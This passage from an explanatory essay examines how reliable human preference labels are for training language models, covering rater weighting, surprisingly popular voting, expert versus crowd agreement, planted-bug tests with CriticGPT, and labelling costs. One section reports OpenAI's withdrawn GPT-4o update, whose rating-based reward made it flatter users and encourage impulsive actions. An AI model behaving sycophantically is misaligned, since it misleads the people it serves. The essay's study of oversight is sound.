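w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice and η is the rater's estimated reliability. The model then trains on a mixture, with weight w on the recorded choice and 1 − w on the opposite one. A rater's new reliability is the average of w over all their labels, and the process repeats.

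Suppose a rater with a reliability of 80% rejects the broken renewal program, but the model gives the rater's choice only a 10% probability. Then w is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. Training puts more than twice as much weight on the broken program as on the one the rater chose. The low w also lowers the rater's estimated reliability, which reduces the influence of their other labels.

The same step helps if the rater clicked on the wrong answer. But a single vote isn't enough for RE-PO to distinguish a misclick from the only evidence of a bug, so it may erase that evidence.

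RE-PO raised win rates by up to seven percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where a language model judges the answers. Cao and colleagues also prove that the method recovers raters' true reliability, but the proof assumes that the model's predictions already match the true preferences. That assumption is false for a failure the model hasn't learned to recognise.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, argue that comparing raters with experts works poorly for preferences, because people can legitimately prefer different answers. They suggest checking whether raters are consistent with themselves, which avoids penalising a lone dissenter. However, they model a bad label as a coin flip by an inattentive rater, so a careful rater who never thinks of leap years would still pass the check.

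### Finding a minority that knows more

Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a voting rule in 2017 that lets the less popular answer win. Each person gives their own answer and predicts how others will answer. The winner is the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

In their best-known example, people say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and predict how others will answer. Many wrongly say yes and expect most others to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg also expect many others to get it wrong. As a result, "no" gets more votes than people predicted on average, even though it loses the majority vote.

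The rule could also work on the two renewal programs, where 40 of 100 raters choose the sound one. Suppose the 80 who missed the bug correctly judge that a quarter of people prefer the sound program's layout, and so predict it will get 25% of the vote. The 20 who noticed the bug realise that a few others will notice it too, and predict 40%. The sound program gets 40% of the vote, which is more than the average prediction of 28%, so the rule picks it.

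Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on questions about US state capitals and general knowledge, dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions, and the prices of artworks. Overall, it made about 21% fewer errors than majority voting. This is good evidence that informed minorities exist and that predictions can help identify them, but most of these questions have definite answers. In preference data, a surprisingly popular answer may just reflect a taste that is more common than people predict.

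Panel size is a bigger obstacle. In the renewal example, the gap between votes and predictions is 12 percentage points. With 100 raters, the standard error of the vote share is about five points, so the gap is fairly clear. With five raters, the standard error is about 22 points, so chance would often decide the result. If only 2% of raters noticed the bug, the gap would shrink to about 1.5 points, and even 100 raters would be far too few to detect it reliably.

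The rule also works only if people who miss the defect underestimate the sound program's support. In the example, they predict 25% because they count only the people who like its layout. If they predicted the actual 40%, the gap would disappear. The rule also fails when no rater notices the defect, because it depends on an informed minority.

### Letting raters talk to each other

Raters can explain their choices to each other in a discussion, but not through a vote. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, researchers agreed on about 65% to 80% of comparisons when they worked separately, depending on how similar the summaries were, and on about 95% when they discussed them.

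Higher agreement after discussion does not by itself show higher accuracy, because the formula that converts agreement into accuracy assumes independent judgments, and discussion removes that independence. Suppose two researchers initially agree on 73% of pairs and are each right on 84%. They are both right on 70% of pairs, both wrong on 3%, and split on 27%. If they discuss every split until one gives way, their agreement rises to 100% regardless of who was right.

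| How they settle a disagreement | Agreement after discussion | Accuracy after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| The person who is right always persuades the other | 100% | 97% |
| Each is equally likely to give way | 100% | 84% |
| The person who is wrong always persuades the other | 100% | 70% |

The 95% figure is compatible with any of these outcomes, or a mixture. Some of the increase probably came from better accuracy, since one person can point to a line in the original post that the other overlooked. But the researchers were also working out together what makes a good summary. On questions of taste, a shared standard raises agreement without making either person more accurate.

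The developer could test whether discussion improved accuracy by comparing the joint decisions with the choices of someone who hadn't taken part. Agreement with an equally skilled outsider would rise from 73% to about 82% if discussion improved accuracy as much as possible, and stay at 73% if the researchers merely gave way at random. As with the three-vote test, this comparison couldn't reveal blind spots that the outsider shared with the researchers. For renewal programs and other tasks with checkable answers, the developer can compare the decisions with the right answer instead.

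The order in which raters do things matters too. Stiennon and colleagues had raters write down what they understood from each summary before reading the original post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. They also gave raters a shared chat room to discuss difficult comparisons. If raters record their choices before such discussions, the developer keeps their independent votes and can see who changed their mind.

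If each rater has a 20% chance of noticing the leap-year bug, at least one of five will notice it 67% of the time. If that rater can demonstrate the crash, the whole group can reach the right answer even if only one person favoured it at first. In the other 33% of cases, no one notices the bug, so the group can only discuss the layout.

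## Whether experts see what other raters miss

Developers who worry that ordinary raters miss too much can hire physicians, lawyers or engineers to judge answers in their own fields. These experts might improve the labels by agreeing more with one another or by noticing more failures. Most published figures measure agreement, which can fall even when raters notice more failures.

Suppose one of two answers contains a wrong drug dose but reads so well that 90% of the raters who miss the error prefer it, while every rater who notices the error prefers the correct answer. In a group where 5% of raters notice, the correct answer gets 14.5% of the votes and two raters agree 75% of the time. In a group where half notice, it gets 55% and two raters agree 50.5% of the time. Raters in the second group are ten times as likely to catch the error, but anyone choosing between the groups by agreement would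 pick the first.

### Experts and crowd workers on the same pairs

In most datasets, only one kind of rater judged each pair, so nobody can check whether experts would have chosen differently. But in MultiPref, two crowd workers and two screened experts judged every pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the two groups across all 10,461 pairs.

The two experts on each MultiPref pair gave different labels 50.1% of the time, although the dataset's creators had assumed that raters within each group would not vary. Experts could pick either answer or call a tie, so guessing would have produced disagreement on about two thirds of pairs if the three labels were equally common. The experts did better than that, but half of the pairs still have no expert majority.

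Jha's main comparison therefore uses only the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed and the two crowd workers also agreed. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs. They named opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs, and in the remaining disagreements one group called a tie. A second dataset, MT-Bench, has judgments from both its authors and recruited experts. Neither group was split on 246 items. The groups differed on 30.5% of these items and named opposite winners on 8.5%.

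Jha calls 9.2% a lower bound because raters tend to be unanimous on easier pairs. However, those reversals make up only 2.5% of the whole dataset. Including the split pairs can raise the figure to 29.8%, but only under a rule that resolves many of them arbitrarily.

It is also unclear how much of the 9.2% has to do with expertise, because two pairs of raters from the same group would sometimes contradict each other too. Suppose there are two options, all comparisons are equally hard, and any two raters agree with probability s. When two pairs of raters are each unanimous, they name opposite winners with probability

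(1 − s)² / (2s²)

This is 6.8% when s is 73%, the agreement rate among InstructGPT's raters, and 9.2% when s is 70%. Random error could therefore account for the whole difference between experts and crowd workers. A better test would use MultiPref's labels and regroup the four raters on each pair into two mixed teams, each with one expert and one crowd worker. If the mixed teams contradicted each other as often as the original groups did, expertise would explain none of the reversals.

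The comparison also can't show which group was right. Experts might have caught errors that crowd workers missed, or just preferred denser answers.

The choice of raters affects how good an AI judge looks. Jha had three open models judge a sample of MultiPref, and all three agreed more often with the crowd majority than with the expert majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. These figures cover only the pairs on which a model chose the same answer in both orders. The models changed their choice on 24% to 45% of pairs when the answers were swapped, so the order of the answers mattered more than the choice of raters.

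### Why the rankings stayed the same

Jha also ranked the six models in each dataset by win rate, using each group's labels separately. Within each dataset, the resulting rankings were identical, but six models are too few for this to show much.

In MultiPref, switching from expert to crowd labels changed models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two neighbouring models swap ranks only if their shifts differ by more than the gap between their win rates. The difference between two models' shifts has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points.

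If six models were evenly spaced over the observed range, neighbours would be 4.0 points apart. Each neighbouring pair would have about a 6% chance of swapping, and the chance that at least one of the five pairs swaps would be 28%. Ten models evenly spaced over the same range would be 2.2 points apart. Each pair would have about a 20% chance of swapping, and the chance that at least one of the nine pairs swaps would be 86%. With twenty models, the chance of at least one swap would be 99.97%.

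A ten-model ranking is clearly less secure than a six-model one, but 86% is a rough estimate. The real gaps between the six models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Jha gives the pair separated by 0.8 points a 38% chance of swapping, and applying the calculation to all five gaps gives about a 60% chance of at least one swap. When Jha resampled the actual data, the rankings differed in only 28% of samples, which is lower than the chance given for that one pair. The calculation may therefore also overstate the risk for longer leaderboards, but real leaderboards often contain clusters of nearly equal models, which makes swaps more likely.

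Even a perfectly stable ranking would be weak evidence about whether experts catch more rare defects. In the earlier example, 2% of one model's answers have a defect. If every expert notices it and no crowd worker does, the model loses all of the affected comparisons under expert labels instead of half, so its win rate falls by one point. Switching raters typically changes win rates by more than that anyway. If experts notice the defect 60% of the time and crowd workers 30%, the difference is only 0.3 points. The ranking would almost certainly look the same whether or not experts were better at catching the defect.

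### How often experts agree

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments from a public test of medical answers, in which physicians decided whether an answer met a particular criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Most cases had two physicians, so agreement was about 77.5%. But 77% of the labels were positive, so two physicians guessing in that proportion would agree 65% of the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of about 0.36, lower than the 0.46 for InstructGPT's raters.

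HealthBench reports 55% to 75% agreement between physicians, according to Borgohain and Mariathas. The lower range may reflect a measure that corrects for the excess of positive labels.

Differences between individual physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in labels, and the criterion explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% was specific to the case or unexplained. The 2.4% measures only whether some physicians are stricter in general, so physicians could still notice different things. If one physician spots a dangerous drug combination that a colleague misses, that difference falls into the 81.8%.

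Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed less when judging cases in their own specialty. That test was weak because the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician usually judged.

Agreement varies widely in other medical studies. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), agreement between physicians was 92% on one set of diagnostic cases and 67% on another. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared a group made up mostly of resident physicians with a more senior group on 82,500 decisions. The average match was 0.772, where 1 is perfect. Two equally senior groups would also disagree, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of experience. Some of the largest disagreements involved plausible answers that left important things implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or who shouldn't take a drug, and a reader can easily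 miss such omissions.

Experts in other fields don't agree more. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had professionals from 44 occupations compare AI work with human work on realistic tasks, such as drafting a legal document or planning a factory layout. They agreed 70.8% of the time, but this counts as half an agreement each case where one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. Two people choosing at random among a win, a loss and a tie would score 56%.

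GDPval also shows how much information a preference label leaves out. Other experts reviewed GPT-5 work that had lost to the human version. They rated it bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time and better than the human's 23% of the time, but the original labels recorded all of these as losses.

Research proposals are even harder to judge. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.57. They agreed least on soundness, the quality most closely related to hidden flaws.

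Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to judge 135 AI-written proposals for safety research. Their benchmark, TASTE, is unrelated to the graphic-design dataset of the same name from Zhu and colleagues. At first, the researchers agreed on 53% of comparisons, barely above chance. They then discussed the proposals in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement with people outside the discussion was 68%, but only on the 65 of 353 comparisons in which the researcher had strong confidence.

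Comparing judgments with those of the outside researchers is a useful test of whether discussion improves them. Across all levels of confidence, agreement with the researchers fell from 53% before discussion to 49% afterwards. For strong-confidence judgments, it rose from 59% to 68%, but with so few comparisons the increase could be chance. Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from 92 pairs for which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate human agreement on these pairs at 77%. That is a fair target for an AI model on the same pairs, but it is a poor guide to how often experts agree on proposals in general.

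| Study | Task | Experts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Does a medical answer meet a criterion? | Physicians | About 77.5%, kappa about 0.36 |
| *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* | Scoring answers to clinical cases | Physicians | 67% to 92% |
| *ClinConsensus* | Does a medical answer meet a criterion? | Two groups of physicians | Match of 0.772 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | AI work against human work | Professionals in 44 occupations | 70.8%, with half credit for ties |
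| Jha, MultiPref | Better answer | Screened experts | 49.9%, with ties as a third option |
| *InsightPro* | Scoring research ideas | Three experts | Correlation of 0.57 |
| Baig and colleagues | Better safety proposal | AI safety researchers | 53% at first, 77% on selected pairs |

Rates of agreement among experts overlap heavily with the 60% to 80% typical of other raters. The comparison is unfair to experts because they tend to get harder material. Still, a developer who hires experts probably won't get much higher agreement.

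### Planted errors

Detection is easier to measure when the tester knows where the errors are. In a planted-error test, the tester inserts errors into answers and gives them to raters who don't know about the errors. The share of errors the raters find directly estimates their detection rate. The test also needs sound answers, because a rater who complained about everything would find every error.

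Such a test can be small. If one group notices 30% of defects and another notices 60%, about 56 independent reviews of defective answers per group are enough to show the difference by the usual statistical standards.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, ran an early test of this kind at OpenAI. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They had access to an AI critic and tried to create bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors, from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, then reviewed the code. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review.

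The contractors caught far fewer of the planted bugs than either ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code, even though the bugs were partly selected for being hard for an AI to find. CriticGPT had an advantage because it learned mostly from planted bugs of the same type, but ChatGPT had no such training.

The models also raised many more false alarms, including trivial complaints and bugs that didn't exist. Models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete or add to them, they wrote much more thorough reviews than people working alone, and about as thorough as CriticGPT's, with fewer false alarms than CriticGPT. People contributed more by rejecting bad comments than by finding new bugs.

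McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on training answers that a first rater had marked "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the criticism. In 24% of these cases, the contractor confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without seeing any criticism, only 6% got a similarly poor rating.

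The gap between 24% and 6% exaggerates how much CriticGPT helped people notice errors. The first figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which probably contained more errors than average, and seeing a criticism may have persuaded some reviewers to agree with it. Still, one person can consider an answer perfect when it has a serious defect that another person recognises once it is pointed out. The other 76% of reports led to no such finding, so checking them all takes a lot of work.

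In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide, without running the code, which of two solutions to a hard competitive programming problem passed all the tests. Criticisms from an early GPT-4-sized model didn't help them significantly. The models that wrote the solutions had needed many attempts to solve such problems, and the critic couldn't find the remaining bugs in a single attempt.

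The planted bugs were also more severe and harder for people to spot than the natural bugs used for comparison. A rater had already caught the natural bugs, so they were probably easier to spot than average. Neither set shows how often people miss the errors that models actually make.

Later work from OpenAI tests AI reviewers rather than people. OpenAI's alignment blog says that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use. OpenAI's newer code reviewer can access the whole codebase and run programs. There is still a trade-off between finding real bugs and avoiding false alarms, but GPT-5.1-Codex did better on both than GPT-5 with the same kind of access.

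The closest recent evidence on differences between people is Chi and colleagues' comparison of lay and clinically trained raters, which used natural failures rather than planted ones. The lay majority missed 40% of the cases that the trained raters had identified, which suggests that training helps people recognise some failures. But the comparison treated the trained raters' judgments as correct, so it couldn't reveal their mistakes. With planted errors, a tester could find out whether the lay raters had missed real failures or just applied a different threshold.

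### Time, tools and sources

When experts do better than other raters, the reason may be their working conditions rather than their expertise. They often have more time, better instructions and access to documents that crowd workers never see. In the subscription program, a beginner with time to test 29 February will find the bug that an experienced engineer may miss by only skimming the code.

McAleese and colleagues think the most important reason contractors caught fewer bugs than the models was that they wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments. They rank lack of specialised knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, second, and the difficulty of some bugs third. If that order is right, asking reviewers to check more things might help more than hiring people with stronger credentials.

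Experts also make careless mistakes when they are short of time. Baig and colleagues gave researchers 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each. In the discussions afterwards, 17% of disagreements came from one person misreading the proposal, and another 9% came from someone not knowing relevant earlier work. More time and a literature search could resolve many of these. They would probably help less with the 23% that came from different expectations about how AI systems behave, or the 21% from different views of what makes research valuable.

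Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing information matters in medicine too. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a prompt lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but no higher than usual when the medical question itself had no settled answer. But missing context explained only about 3% of the total variation, so fixing it wouldn't remove most disagreements.

*MedRealMM* (2026) reports related evidence from physicians who wrote answers instead of judging them. The researchers gave physicians ample time and free access to reference materials for 200 cases, and concluded from the results that ordinary online replies don't show the best physicians can do. Physicians can therefore perform quite differently under different working conditions.

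To separate the effect of expertise from that of time and tools, a developer could give the same planted defects to experts and non-experts, with half of each group working under the usual time limit and half getting more time and better tools. If non-experts with the extra time and tools matched experts under the usual limit, the developer could choose the cheaper option. Reviewers might also need both expertise and the extra time and tools. A reviewer who has never heard of a drug interaction may not think to look it up, however much time they have.

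### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had been uneasy before the launch.

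In OpenAI's usual tests, automated evaluations of the update were generally positive, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. A few of OpenAI's own testers, who spend considerable time with each new model and know its intended behaviour well, said the model felt "slightly" off. OpenAI chose the positive results over these impressions and launched the update.

The trial did measure whether users liked the model. More users would have made that measurement more precise, but would not have revealed that they liked the model partly because it flattered them. Similar feedback had also influenced training, since the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably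 amplified the shift.

OpenAI's testers noticed that something had changed, but they didn't explicitly identify it as sycophancy. People at the company had discussed that risk for some time. Some testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch, so it couldn't check whether the testers' unease pointed to a larger problem.

This account also comes from the company, after it knew the outcome. OpenAI doesn't report how many testers objected, or how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be fine. Their objections should have carried more weight if such doubts are rare, but were weak evidence if testers feel uneasy about half of all updates. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as possible reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

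### What expert labels cost

In the example where 2% of one model's answers have a defect, crowd raters who notice it 30% of the time need about 292,000 votes. Experts who notice it 60% of the time would need a quarter as many, or about 73,000, so hiring them saves money only if an expert vote costs less than four times as much as a crowd vote.

Patwardhan and colleagues report that experts in GDPval took an average of 109 minutes to review a piece of demanding work, at an estimated cost of $86 based on median wages. At that rate, 73,000 votes would cost about $6.3 million, and experts would be cheaper only if a crowd vote cost more than $21.50. The true cost is probably higher, since the experts had an average of 14 years' experience and could expect to earn more than the median wage.

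Most preference comparisons are much quicker than that. At the same rate of about $47 an hour, a ten-minute comparison would cost about $7.90, and experts would be worth hiring if a crowd vote cost more than about $2. This assumes that experts can reach 60% in ten minutes. If they need 50 minutes, as McAleese and colleagues' contractors typically did, the break-even price of a crowd vote rises to about $10.

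For some defects, collecting more crowd votes won't correct the result, however little each vote costs. The broken leap-year program won 60 to 40 when 20% of raters noticed the bug. If 60% had noticed and the rest had kept the same taste in layout, the correct program would have won 70 to 30.

Experts' time is much better spent looking for defects and reporting them than voting. The table compares three uses of their time. The last row assumes that someone can confirm each report, for example by running the program.

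| Task | Raters notice 30% | Raters notice 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed on random pairs | 292,000 | 73,000 |
| Votes needed on pairs known to have the defect | 117 | 30 |
| Answers to read for a 95% chance of one confirmed report | About 500 | About 250 |

At $86 each, 250 expert reviews would cost about $21,500, compared with $6.3 million for the votes. One confirmed report shows that the defect exists, but not how common it is. The developer can then search for similar answers, write a test or collect labels on the affected pairs.

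Experts have less of an advantage here because doubling the detection rate halves the number of answers to read, instead of dividing it by four. An expert review is therefore worth only two crowd reviews. At GDPval's prices, crowd workers would be cheaper if a crowd review cost less than $43 and they actually noticed 30% of the defects. If they noticed 3%, they would have to read about 5,000 answers.
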